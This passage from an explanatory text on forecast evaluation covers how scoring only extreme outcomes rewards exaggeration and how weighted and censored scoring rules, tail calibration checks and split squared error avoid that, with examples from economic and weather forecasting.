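For inflation, all four models have a lower restricted CRPS four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, so they appear to forecast high inflation better with less information. Over all quarters, every model does worse at the longer horizon, as expected. The longer-range forecasts may have given more probability to high inflation, because they were wider or too high on average. This would have improved their scores in the high-inflation quarters that the evaluator kept. In the other nine tenths of quarters, the fixed AR model's CRPS rises from about 0.16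 in the current quarter to 0.19 four quarters ahead.

The threshold-weighted CRPS emphasises the same low growth and high inflation as the restricted score, but it keeps the other quarters. The time-varying AR model ranks first again under this score, except for a tie with the VAR model for growth four quarters ahead, and the VAR model returns to last place for current-quarter inflation. Since the original order is mostly restored, the change in the ranking came from discarding the other quarters rather than from emphasising low growth and high inflation. The evidence is weaker than for the ordinary CRPS because the p-values were generally larger.

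### Forecasters who called the surprise

The same selection can affect people's reputations. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that correctly predicting an extreme event may indicate poor forecasting ability. They derived this from a formal model and supported it with two laboratory experiments and data from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters.

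*The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, an account from Fang's university, NYU Stern, explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who considers all the available information seldom predicts one. Someone who overreacts to a signal predicts them more often, and is therefore more likely to have predicted the one that happened.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Let the outcome follow $N(0,1)$, and let each forecaster see a signal equal to the outcome plus independent noise, also with variance 1. A careful forecaster reports half the signal, which minimizes expected squared error because half of the signal's variance is noise. An overreactor reports the whole signal. An extreme is again an outcome above 1.64, and a forecaster calls it if the forecast is also above 1.64.

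| | Careful forecaster | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error, all cases | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cases in which they predict an extreme | 1% | 12% |
| Extremes that they called | 12% | 65% |
| Predicted extremes that came true | 62% | 27% |

If the two types are equally common, 84% of the people who correctly predicted any given extreme will be overreactors. An employer who hires from this group will mostly get overreactors, whose squared error is twice that of the other type. The last row, which includes the failed predictions, correctly shows which type is more accurate.

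The survey data show the same pattern. Denrell and Fang used three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, published by Warwick Business School at Denrell's university. The investment blog Daily Speculations, which is hostile to the study, gives more detail. The data ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005. An outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and the measure of success was how often a forecaster had also been more than 20% away from the average on those occasions. Across forecasters, this measure correlated at 0.53 with average forecast error, so those who did well on the extreme outcomes tended to have larger errors overall.

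The overall error includes the surprises, where the bold forecasters should have had an advantage. The positive correlation is therefore more striking, since their errors elsewhere must have outweighed that advantage. But a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28% of the variation between forecasters, so some who called the extremes may well have been good.

Daily Speculations fairly objects that three years is short and that the measure is unfamiliar. All the forecasters faced the same few surprises, so adding more forecasters to the sample would not have made up for the short period. The 20% threshold is also easy to meet when interest rates are low. US short-term rates were near 1% for part of the period, so a miss of 0.2 percentage points could count as extreme. The blog also objects that people whose forecasts are often far from the average will naturally have larger errors. This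 is close to Denrell and Fang's own argument and doesn't refute it, but it does mean that the correlation is better evidence about boldness than about crises.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is about a related problem, which experts the public hears. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions over 20 years from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Lerch and colleagues report his finding that experts who "know one big thing" tended to make overly extreme predictions and to do worse than those who "know many little things". They also report that the more media attention experts received, the less accurate their predictions were.

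Tetlock asked for the predictions in advance and scored them whatever happened, so his result does not depend on selecting outcomes. It suggests that journalists may favour exaggeration even before the outcome is known. It is unclear whether bold experts attract the media or frequent interviews encourage experts to be bold. Tetlock offered psychological reasons why extreme predictions appeal to both forecasters and their audience.

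### Recessions and expansions

Economists select periods more often than they select forecasters. Marcelle Chauvet and Simon Potter made an influential case for selecting periods in a 2013 handbook chapter, *Forecasting Output*, which compared forecasts of US GDP growth between 1992 and 2011. Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, summarise its two main findings. Models made larger errors in recessions than in expansions, and sophisticated models had most of their advantage over a simple AR benchmark in recessions. In expansions, they were often no better than the benchmark or even worse.

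Siliverstovs and Wochner extended the comparison to 216 US indicators, including employment, prices, interest rates and exchange rates, with forecasts for 1985 to mid-2018. Their main model, a dynamic factor model, adds five common factors to an AR model. These factors summarise the movements of 102 other series. They divided the factor model's root mean squared error by that of the AR model alone, so a ratio below 1 means the factor model was more accurate. The table shows the median ratio across the indicators and, in brackets, the share of indicators with a ratio below 1.

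| Horizon | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.000 (50%) | 1.009 (39%) | 0.953 (62%) |
| Two quarters | 1.006 (46%) | 1.038 (25%) | 0.943 (63%) |
| Four quarters | 1.006 (48%) | 1.065 (25%) | 0.913 (69%) |

*State-dependent evaluation of predictive ability* (*Journal of Forecasting*, 2021) concludes that averages over the full record are influenced too much by recessions, and can make a model look significantly better overall when it is worse most of the time.

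The complaint about averages is partly right, because a few bad quarters can dominate a mean squared error. But the US recession committee sets its dates afterwards, so separate results for recessions and expansions are hard to interpret. Suppose growth averages 1% in expansion quarters and −1% in recession quarters, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points within each, and one quarter in ten belongs to a recession. An optimist always forecasts 1.0% and a pessimist always forecasts 0.6%. Both are 0.2 points from the long-run mean of 0.8%, which is the best constant forecast, so both have a mean squared error of 0.65.

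The pessimist's root mean squared error is 19% lower than the optimist's in recessions and 28% higher in expansions. An economist who saw only these two figures might advise people to use the pessimist's forecasts in recessions, although the pessimist cannot predict when one will occur.

The factor model follows the same pattern. It nearly ties with its rival overall, but does better in recessions and worse in expansions. Its lead in recessions may reflect better information, since it draws on many more series than its rival and some of them may give a real warning. A forecaster in the middle of a long recession may also have good evidence of it before the committee announces anything. But scoring recessions and expansions separately can't show whether the lead comes from better information or from a stronger reaction to bad news, because false alarms end up in the expansion sample.

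The problem should be worst for indicators such as output and employment, which help define a recession, because picking recession quarters partly means picking quarters by their outcomes. This is much less true of exchange rates.

Two choices in the study made the comparison depend more directly on the outcomes. First, at longer horizons, Siliverstovs and Wochner extended each recession by up to three quarters, because growth measured over a whole year reaches its low point later. This matched the sample more closely to the low outcomes. They report similar conclusions with the official dates and with dates shifted by the same number of quarters. Second, they replaced extreme values, including 106 of the quarterly values that the models had to forecast, with the median of the five preceding values. This affected less than 0.25% of the data, but if many of the replacements were in 2008 and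 2009, the share of values replaced in the recession sample would be much larger.

A comparison by recession dates is still useful for finding out where a model's errors arose, but a central bank can't use it to choose a model for this quarter. For that, the bank needs a comparison split by an indicator whose value it already knows.

*Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, by Florens Odendahl, Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan, presents tests that let the accuracy of one forecast, or the difference in accuracy between two, depend on an economic variable. Accuracy can change abruptly or gradually, and the threshold is estimated from the data, so economists don't need official recession dates. In one application, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates did not help forecast US share returns on average, but forecasts using it beat a benchmark when GDP growth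 was low.

Such a result can guide the choice of forecast only if it uses the last published growth figure, not growth in the quarter being forecast. Even then, the evaluator uses the same data to choose the threshold and to test whether the forecasts differ in accuracy, so the test must allow for the search for a threshold, as their tests do.

Scoring only recession quarters can be fair if forecasters were asked how much the economy would grow if a recession occurred. Some economists now issue separate growth forecasts for a recession and for an expansion, and the recession forecast should be judged on recession quarters.

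### How much can eleven quarters show?

Even an evaluator who accepted the restricted scores would have little evidence for ranking one model above the other. In the study by Lerch and colleagues, the fixed AR model beats the time-varying one on low-growth quarters by an average of 0.005 when forecasting the current quarter. Over the 11 low-growth quarters, that adds up to 0.055, less than a tenth of the model's average penalty for a single quarter, so a slightly different result in one quarter could have reversed the order. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the average lead is 0.100, which still adds up to little more than one quarter's average penalty.

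With 11 unrelated quarters, the average score difference must be about 0.67 standard deviations to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. With all 106 quarters, 0.19 would be enough. But low-growth quarters come in spells. The United States had three recessions between 1985 and mid-2018, which lasted two, three and six quarters, counting from the quarter after each peak. If score differences within the same recession have a correlation of 0.5, these 11 quarters contain about as much information as four unrelated ones.

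Adding more indicators helps less than it seems to, because they all cover the same recessions. The 216 series in the study by Siliverstovs and Wochner covered only three, and more than half of the recession quarters came from the financial crisis. The factor model did better for 62% to 69% of the series, which is good evidence about those recessions but much weaker evidence about the next one. Chauvet and Potter's period included only two recessions.

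Waiting for more data is impractical. If a tenth of quarters count as extreme, it takes 250 years to collect a hundred of them, and by then both the economy and the models would have changed. A more practical check is to leave out one recession at a time and see whether the ranking stays the same, though without 2008–09 only five recession quarters would remain.

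## Can a score for probability forecasts emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration?

A score can emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration. One example is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which put the time-varying growth model back in first place. A restricted score goes wrong because the evaluator keeps only some of the outcomes but leaves the forecasts unchanged. The evaluator can fix this either by restricting every forecast to the extreme outcomes too, or by keeping every case and merging all the ordinary outcomes into one.

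*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (De Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) shows the need for such scores with a vase that holds one silver ball, two orange ones and three blue ones. Jim draws a ball and wins a car if it is silver. If he loses, the ball's colour doesn't matter to him. Neither he nor his friend Pam knows how many balls of each colour there are. Jim guesses one silver, four orange and one blue, while Pam guesses two silver, one orange and three blue. Jim is right about his chance of winning, and Pam thinks it is twice as high as it is. The table gives their expected logarithmic scores for four ways of treating the draws.

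| Draws scored | Forecasts | Jim | Pam |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Unchanged | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Silver only | Unchanged | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| Silver only | Cut down to silver | 0 | 0 |
| All | Orange and blue merged | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Pam wins on the ordinary score because she is right about the blue balls, which don't matter to Jim, and on the restricted score because she overstates the chance of silver. Cutting the forecasts down to silver removes the advantage of overstating, but both forecasts then give silver 100%, so they tie. Only merging orange and blue into one outcome puts Jim first.

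### Cutting the forecast down to the extremes

If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is the true distribution reweighted in the same way. Holzmann and Klar turn this fact into a remedy. The evaluator reweights every forecast before scoring it, so nobody gains by doing so in advance. For a forecast density $f$ and a weight function $w$ between 0 and 1, the reweighted forecast and its score are

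$$f_w(y)=\frac{w(y)f(y)}{\int w(z)f(z)\,dz},$$
$$S(f,y;w)=w(y)\,S_0(f_w,y).$$

When $w$ is 1 above a threshold and 0 elsewhere, $f_w$ is the forecaster's own distribution for the outcome, given that it passes the threshold. The score is proper because, if the true density is $g$ and $c=\int w(z)g(z)\,dz$,

$$E_g[w(Y)S_0(f_w,Y)]=c\,E_{g_w}[S_0(f_w,Y)].$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $f_w=g_w$, since $S_0$ is proper, and an honest forecaster who reports $g$ achieves that.

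With the logarithmic score as $S_0$, this gives the conditional likelihood score that Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk had proposed earlier (apart from a term that is the same for every forecast):

$$\mathrm{CL}(f,y)=-w(y)\log\frac{f(y)}{\int w(z)f(z)\,dz}.$$

On one day in the neighbouring town, the true distribution has a mean of 24 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the afternoon reaches 32 °C. An honest forecaster gives a density of 0.0135 at 32 °C and a probability of 0.0668 of passing 30 °C, so their conditional likelihood score is $-\log(0.0135/0.0668)$, or 1.60. A forecaster who cut off everything below 30 °C in advance also scores 1.60, although the restricted logarithmic score would have put them 2.7 ahead of the honest one.

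Someone who forecasts too warm, with a mean of 28 °C, no longer wins either. On average over the afternoons above 30 °C, the warm forecaster does 1.44 better than the honest one on the restricted logarithmic score, but 0.09 worse on the conditional likelihood score. The deficit is small because the two forecasts have nearly the same shape above 30 °C.

Allen and colleagues apply the same operation to kernel scores, a family of proper scores based on a distance between outcomes. The CRPS belongs to this family and uses absolute distance. Its outcome-weighted version is the CRPS of the reweighted forecast, multiplied by the weight of the outcome. If an ensemble has members at 26, 28, 29, 31 and 33 °C and the threshold is 30 °C, only the members at 31 and 33 °C remain. For an outcome of 32 °C, their average distance from the outcome is 1 °C. Half their average distance from each other, counting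 each member's zero distance from itself, is 0.5 °C, so the score is 0.5 °C.

The outcome-weighted CRPS is undefined when no ensemble member passes the threshold, because no members remain to score. Dropping these days removes exactly the cases where the ensemble missed the extreme entirely.

### Two meanings of "outcome-weighted"

Recent weather papers use a similar name for a different kind of score. The "outcome-weighted MSE" in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* is the mean squared error over only the cases in which an extreme occurred. It is a restricted score, and the paper warns that it raises the forecaster's dilemma. The outcome-weighted CRPS also uses only those cases, but it is proper because the evaluator also conditions the forecast distribution on an extreme occurring. A single-number forecast can't be conditioned this way because it contains no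 distribution.

### The missing probability

Two forecasts that give a 7% and a 90% chance of passing 30 °C get the same conditional likelihood score if their densities have the same shape above 30 °C. Holzmann and Klar call such a score proportionally locally proper, because its expected penalty is smallest whenever the forecast density in the region of interest is proportional to the true one. They find it remarkable that the score doesn't distinguish these forecasts even though calculating it requires each forecast's tail probability.

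Their remedy is to add a proper score for whether the event happens. Write $p_f=\int w(z)f(z)\,dz$ for the forecast probability of the region of interest, and let $s$ be any strictly proper score for a yes/no event, such as the Brier score. The extra term is

$$w(y)\,s(p_f,1)+(1-w(y))\,s(p_f,0).$$

This term restores the cases in which nothing extreme happened, including the false alarms. When the true chance is 6.7%, a forecaster who states it has an expected logarithmic score of 0.25 for the event, while one who states 50% has 0.69 (lower is better).

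The free choice of $s$ is convenient but also a weakness. An evaluator who adds the Brier score to the outcome-weighted CRPS is adding a number without a unit to a number in degrees. Converting the temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the CRPS term by 1.8 but leaves the Brier score unchanged, which could change the ranking. De Punder and colleagues make the related objection that the sum no longer measures the distance between forecast and truth as the original score did, and that the added term can dominate the sum for rare events.

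### Merging the ordinary outcomes

If the added term is the logarithmic score, the two parts combine into the censored likelihood score, which also comes from Diks and colleagues. For a threshold $t$ it is

$$\mathrm{CSL}(f,y)=\begin{cases}-\log f(y), & y>t,\\ -\log F(t), & y\le t.\end{cases}$$

Above the threshold, this is the ordinary logarithmic score. Below it, the evaluator records only that the outcome was ordinary, and scores the total probability the forecaster gave to ordinary outcomes. Statisticians call this censoring. The score is proper because it is the logarithmic score for a simplified temperature, and an honest forecast of the temperature is also an honest forecast of the simplified one.

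When the true mean is 24 °C, the warm forecaster gives temperatures at or below 30 °C a probability of 69%, compared with 93% in the honest forecast. It therefore loses an extra 0.30 on each afternoon that stays in that range, while it still gains an average of 1.44 on each afternoon above 30 °C. But there are 14 afternoons at or below 30 °C for each one above, so it loses about 4.2 for every 1.44 it gains.

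The threshold-weighted CRPS does the same for the CRPS. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed it in the paper that showed why weighting by the outcome fails, and its formula is

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz .$$

The threshold-weighted score differs from the improper version only in that its weight depends on the threshold, $w(z)$, instead of the outcome, $w(y)$. The evaluator decides in advance how much the Brier score at each threshold $z$ counts, then scores every threshold on every day. An honest forecaster minimises the expected penalty at every threshold, and so also minimises the expected weighted total, provided no weight is negative.

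Allen and colleagues showed that the score is also an ordinary CRPS after a transformation. If the weight is 1 above $t$ and 0 below, the evaluator replaces every value $z$, in the forecast and in the outcome, by

$$v(z)=\max(z,t),$$

and then calculates the usual CRPS. Everything below the threshold moves up to the threshold, where forecast and outcome can no longer differ. For other weight functions, $v$ is a function whose slope at $z$ is $w(z)$, so the transformation stretches the scale where outcomes matter and flattens it where they don't.

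With a threshold of 30 °C, the earlier ensemble becomes 30, 30, 30, 31 and 33. If the afternoon reaches 32 °C, the average distance to the outcome is 1.6 and half the average distance between members is 0.56, so the score is 1.04 °C. If the afternoon reaches only 27 °C, the outcome is also raised to 30, and the score is 0.8 − 0.56 = 0.24 °C, which penalises the forecast for giving some probability to temperatures above 30 °C that did not occur.

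Suppose the ensemble's operators now add 3 degrees to every member. The penalty on the hot afternoon falls from 1.04 to 0.60, but on the cool afternoon it rises from 0.24 to 1.40. If these are the only two possible results, the exaggeration lowers the expected penalty only when the chance of the hot one is more than about 72%, but the original ensemble gave temperatures above 30 °C a 40% chance.

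The threshold-weighted CRPS is defined even when every ensemble member misses the extreme. If all members are below 30 °C and the afternoon temperature reaches 32 °C, the score is 2 °C, whereas the outcome-weighted version is undefined.

### The extremist again

Lerch and colleagues applied these scores to the simulation in which the extremist, who adds 2.5 to every forecast, had won on the highest 5% of outcomes. The sharp weight in the table is 1 from 1.64 upwards and 0 below. The smooth weight rises from 0 to 1, following a normal distribution function centred on the same value with a standard deviation of 1.

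| Forecast | twCRPS, sharp | twCRPS, smooth | Conditional likelihood, sharp | Censored likelihood, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.018 | 0.053 | below 0.001 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 0.019 | 0.062 | 0.002 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.093 | 2.205 |

The perfect forecast is again first and the extremist last in every column. The restricted CRPS had put the extremist ahead, with a score of 0.79 against 0.96. The cases it used make up 5% of the record, so they can add at most 0.05 × 0.79, or 0.04, to the extremist's threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.575. More than nine tenths of that score therefore comes from cases in which nothing extreme happened.

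The censored likelihood score is the sum of the conditional likelihood score and the logarithmic score for the event. The extremist's 2.205 therefore consists of 0.093 for the shape of the tail and 2.112 for the probability of reaching it. An evaluator who used only the conditional likelihood score would still rank the extremist last, but would miss most of the forecast's error.

The unconditional forecast, which ignores the signal, scores almost as well as the perfect one on the sharply weighted CRPS. Most outcomes are far below 1.64, and in those cases both forecasts assign little probability to extremes, so they receive almost no penalty. The gap is wider with the smooth weight, which also counts fairly high outcomes. A proper score does not guarantee that a test on a record of normal length could detect such gaps.

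### What it means for a score to be local

A weighted score is localising if two forecasts that agree throughout the region of interest get the same score whatever the outcome. A localising score is strictly locally proper if it is proper and its expected penalty is smallest only when the forecast matches the true distribution throughout that region. The forecast must have the right total probability there as well as the right shape. The censored likelihood score is strictly locally proper. Holzmann and Klar proved that the threshold-weighted CRPS is too when the region is everything above or below a single threshold.

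When the region of interest is a band, the threshold-weighted CRPS also depends on which side of the band a forecaster puts the remaining probability. Suppose a central bank cares about inflation between 1% and 3%, and two forecasters both spread a probability of 60% evenly over that band. One puts the remaining 40% above 3% and the other puts it below 1%. If inflation turns out to be 3.5%, the threshold-weighted CRPS is 0.24 for the first and 1.04 for the second, although their forecasts are identical inside the band. This happens because the score treats values below the band as if they were at its lower end and values above it as if they were at its upper end. The censored likelihood score combines the probability on both sides, so it is 0.92 for both forecasters.

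This is a defect only if the evaluator has no interest in the difference. A central bank that raises interest rates when inflation is too high and lowers them when it is too low would probably want the score to reflect the difference. De Punder and colleagues accept that non-localising scores can have merits in particular applications.

### Censoring with any score

De Punder and colleagues generalised the idea behind the censored likelihood score. Let $A$ be the region of interest. The evaluator keeps the forecast unchanged inside $A$ and assigns all the remaining probability to one artificial outcome, written ∗. Any observation outside $A$ also becomes ∗. The evaluator then applies the original scoring rule to the censored forecast and observation.

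If the original rule is strictly proper for censored distributions, the resulting rule is strictly locally proper. The expected penalty is smallest only when the censored forecast equals the censored true distribution, and because censoring changes nothing inside $A$, the forecast must then match the true distribution there. Unlike Holzmann and Klar's method, this one doesn't require the evaluator to choose a second score. For smooth weights, de Punder and colleagues interpret $w(y)$ as the probability that the evaluator sees the outcome $y$ and not just ∗.

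With the logarithmic score, this construction gives the censored likelihood score. The CRPS depends on distances between outcomes, and there is no distance between 32 °C and ∗, so the evaluator has to place ∗ somewhere on the scale. Placing it at the threshold gives exactly the threshold-weighted CRPS. For a band, the natural places are its two ends. De Punder and colleagues split the probability outside the band between the two ends in a proportion that doesn't depend on the forecast, using the share of observations below the band. The score is then strictly locally proper for bands as well. They published the final version in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2026.

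In medical research, the data are often already censored. A study may end before some patients have had the event being forecast, so only a minimum time is known for them. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, apply the same principle by censoring the forecast in the way that the study censored the patient and then scoring it. When the censoring times vary and are only partly known, they average the score over the possible times. They use weights that don't depend on the forecast, because in their experiments scores that took the weights from the forecast sometimes ranked the true distribution below a wrong one.

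*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) applies the theorem of de Punder and colleagues to the case where all observation stops at the same time, and again arrives at the threshold-weighted CRPS. This score can be used to evaluate forecasts on long-dated questions before their deadline. The 100 questions from before, for example, are about events that each have a 3% chance of happening in any year. If the forecasters have given a distribution for the date of each event, an evaluator can score all 100 questions after two years by merging every later date into "not yet". On whether each event has happened by then, the correct forecast is 5.9%, with an expected Brier score of 0.06. A forecaster who was certain that every event would happen within two years has an expected score of 0.94. The evaluation covers only the first two years of each forecast, and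 forecasters must give more than a single probability for the final deadline.

### Several variables at once

Floods often follow several days of rain that are not extreme individually. Evaluators score forecasts of such combinations with the energy score, which replaces the absolute difference in the CRPS with the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Allen and colleagues weight this score by first transforming the lists with a function $v$. If $v$ leaves every combination in the region of interest unchanged and moves all the others to one fixed point, the weighted score is localising. It is also strictly locally proper if the forecast assigns zero probability to that point before the transformation.

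Suppose flooding requires more than 20 mm of rain on each of two days, and the fixed point is (20, 20). A forecaster predicts exactly 26 mm on the first day and 28 mm on the second, but 26 mm and 12 mm fall. Because the second day was too dry for flooding, the outcome moves to (20, 20), which is 6 mm from the forecast on the first day and 8 mm on the second. The score is $\sqrt{6^2+8^2}$, or 10 mm. The ordinary energy score would be 16 mm, the full error on the second day.

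An evaluator could also replace any value below 20 with 20 on each day separately. The outcome would become (26, 20) and the score 8 mm. As Allen and colleagues point out, a weight function doesn't determine a single transformation, so the evaluator has to decide what the comparison is for. When each day is transformed separately, the score also depends on how much rain the forecaster expected on a single wet day, even when no flood was possible.

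They treat the variogram score the same way. It compares the predicted and observed differences between pairs of values, such as rainfall at neighbouring stations, and is more sensitive than the energy score to errors in how the values depend on each other.

### Choosing the weight function

Any non-negative weight on thresholds keeps the CRPS proper, so propriety gives little guidance on which weight to choose. But the weight must be the same for all the forecasts in the comparison. De Punder and colleagues give an example with a score that breaks this rule, because its region of interest is the central part of each forecast's own distribution. The true distribution in their example is normal with variance 1. If the region leaves out more than about 5% of the forecast's probability, a forecast with half the true variance gets a better expected score than the true distribution. Mitchell and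 Weale, who used this score in 2023, did not intend it for comparing rival forecasts.

In Gneiting and Ranjan's quantile-weighted CRPS, the emphasis depends on the forecast's own quantiles. The CRPS is also a sum of penalties for those quantiles, and because each penalty is proper for its own level, the evaluator can give some levels more weight than others without rewarding exaggeration. This suits a bank that has to report the loss it expects to exceed on 1% of days, whatever that loss may be.

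Weather thresholds usually have to vary by place and season. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) evaluates forecasts for 2022 using thresholds based on the climate of 1979 to 2017, so nothing that happened in the test year could affect them. *Beyond the record* (2026) sets the threshold at each place's previous record and then at levels further beyond it. For a given forecast and outcome, raising the threshold can't increase the penalty, because the score then sums penalties over fewer thresholds. A lower score at a higher threshold therefore doesn't mean that the forecasts are better there.

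A weight can also remove differences that don't matter. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) evaluates short-range forecasts of radar images, with values down to −32.5 dBZ, which means no echo. Differences among the low values dominated the ordinary CRPS, although they all mean dry weather. The study therefore raised all values below 10 dBZ to 10 dBZ, and the score then emphasised rain without any selection of cases.

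A score with a sharp threshold does not measure accuracy below it, so *Beyond the record* also reports the ordinary CRPS. The threshold-weighted CRPS also has the unit of the outcome, so in an average over many places, a region where extremes pass the threshold by 50 mm can count ten times as much as one where they pass it by 5 mm. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) proposes scores that avoid this, on the grounds that drains and roads are built for local conditions and accuracy matters equally everywhere.

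A small ensemble also gets a worse expected CRPS than a large one drawn from the same distribution. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) therefore gives a "fair" version of the threshold-weighted score, which divides the sum of distances between the $M$ members by $M(M-1)$ instead of $M^2$. For the five-member ensemble on the hot afternoon, this lowers the score from 1.04 to 0.90 °C.

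### Can the tail be trusted?

A good weighted score does not guarantee that a forecast's extreme probabilities are right. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that for any proper score there is a forecast with the wrong tail whose expected score is as close as one likes to that of the truth. Suppose a forecast mixes 99.9% of the true distribution with 0.1% of a distribution that has a much fatter tail. Under the CRPS, weighted or not, its extra expected penalty is a millionth of the extra penalty for the fat-tailed distribution alone. But if the true chance of some disaster is one in a million and the fat-tailed distribution puts it at 10%, the mixture overstates it about a hundredfold.

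Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together doesn't remove this limitation. They propose checking the calibration of the tail directly, in two parts that match the two parts of the censored likelihood score.

The first part concerns how often extremes occur. The occurrence ratio is the number of outcomes above the threshold divided by the number that the forecaster expected:

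$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1\{y_i>t\}}{\sum_i \bigl(1-F_i(t)\bigr)} .$$

The ratio of observed to expected events should be close to 1, and a higher value means the forecaster understated the risk. Suppose the neighbouring town has 100 days with an ideal forecast of 24 °C and 100 with 28 °C. The ideal forecaster expects 37.5 afternoons above 30 °C, and about that many will occur. A forecaster who adds 2 degrees every day expects 65.9, so their ratio will be about 0.57.

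The second part concerns how severe the extremes are. For each outcome above the threshold, the evaluator calculates

$$z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)},$$

the share of the forecast's own tail that lies below the outcome. If the forecast mean is 24 °C and the afternoon reaches 32, $z$ is 0.66, so the outcome lies at the 66th percentile of what the forecaster expected of afternoons above 30. For a calibrated forecaster, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This check uses only the extreme cases, but it is sound because it compares each outcome with the forecast for extreme cases.

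Allen, Koh and colleagues show with two examples why an evaluator needs both parts. A forecaster who doubles the probability of every outcome in the tail gets the distribution of severities right, but the occurrence ratio is one half. A second forecaster knows how often days are dangerous but not which days. This forecaster's probabilities are right on average, so the ratio is 1. But the largest outcomes come on the dangerous days, when the forecaster mostly expected something milder, so too many outcomes fall at the top end of the forecast tails.

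The two parts combine into a single curve. For each $u$ between 0 and 1, the evaluator counts the extreme outcomes with $z_i\le u$ and divides by the expected number of extremes. The result should be close to $u$. Tail calibration is defined in the limit as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome, so in practice the evaluator looks at several high thresholds, balancing how extreme each one is against how many outcomes exceed it.

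In one simulation, a forecaster knew each day's conditions but overstated the typical size of the outcome by 40%. The curves showed the overstatement at every threshold. As the threshold rises, the occurrence ratio tends to 1.4⁻⁴, so very extreme events happen only about a quarter as often as predicted. The ideal forecaster passed the check, but so did one who knew only the long-run distribution. To tell those two apart, Allen, Koh and colleagues sorted the cases by the day's conditions, which is a safe selection, and drew a curve for each group, and the long-run forecast then failed.

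### Rain in central Europe

They also examined real one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, with 81,548 pairs of forecast and observation. They compared the 51-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with two statistically corrected versions, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on a generalised extreme value distribution, which statisticians developed for maxima.

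Both corrections gave much more reliable forecasts overall than the raw ensemble. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better than the extreme value version's, but its tail was too light and its forecasts of heavy rain were badly miscalibrated. The extreme value version was close to tail calibrated, so an evaluator who looked only at the average CRPS would have chosen the wrong version for flood warnings.

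Formal tests support the extreme value version less clearly than the curves do. For thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, its p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 in the tests of severities and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 in the tests of the occurrence ratio. At the 5% level, it fails one of the two tests at each threshold. But the tests treat all pairs as independent, and a single storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day, so the p-values are probably too small. For 10 and 15 mm, every other method had p-values of practically zero on both tests.

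When Allen, Koh and colleagues wrote their paper, no methods existed for correcting a miscalibrated tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) trains a model for tail calibration by minimising a combination of a weighted and an unweighted score. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) uses a fixed threshold, such as the level at which an operator must act, instead of the limit. It notes that a good result averaged over all cases does not establish calibration in particular circumstances or at other thresholds.

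Wessel and colleagues calculated occurrence ratios for three-day-ahead forecasts of record-breaking heat in 2022. The European Centre's physics-based ensemble had a ratio of 1.48, meaning that records occurred about 1.5 times as often as it predicted. After a standard statistical correction, the ratio fell to 0.72, so the corrected forecasts overstated the risk. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the normal distribution used in the correction has too heavy a tail for record heat. The AI model WeatherNext 2 had a ratio of about 0.97.

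## What can be done when the forecast is a single number?

Weighted scores such as the threshold-weighted CRPS need a probability for each possible outcome, which a single-number forecast such as 28 °C doesn't provide. In 2017 Lerch and colleagues concluded that for single-number forecasts there was "no obvious way to abate the forecaster's dilemma" while emphasising extremes. Taggart quotes this conclusion and offers a remedy.

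Forecasts of the median already had one. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one value $x$, the threshold-weighted CRPS for outcomes above $t$ becomes

$$|\max(x,t)-\max(y,t)| .$$

This score, like the ordinary absolute error, is consistent for the median, and the UK Met Office has used it to report on its temperature forecasts. But many forecasts are of the mean, including those from AI weather models trained to minimise squared error.

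### Splitting the squared error

Taggart splits the squared error at a threshold $t$ into two parts, $(x-y)^2=S_1+S_2$. $S_1$ emphasises outcomes below the threshold and $S_2$ those above it. With $(z)_+$ for the larger of $z$ and 0, the upper part is

$$S_2(x,y)=(y-t)_+^2-(x-t)_+^2$$
$$-\,2(y-x)(x-t)_+ ,$$

and $S_1$ is the remainder. The formula is easier to read case by case.

| Case | Forecast $x$ | Outcome $y$ | Upper part $S_2$ |
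|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Above $t$ | Above $t$ | $(x-y)^2$ |
| Miss | At or below $t$ | Above $t$ | $(y-t)^2$ |
| False alarm | Above $t$ | At or below $t$ | $(x-t)^2+2(x-t)(t-y)$ |
| Neither | At or below $t$ | At or below $t$ | 0 |

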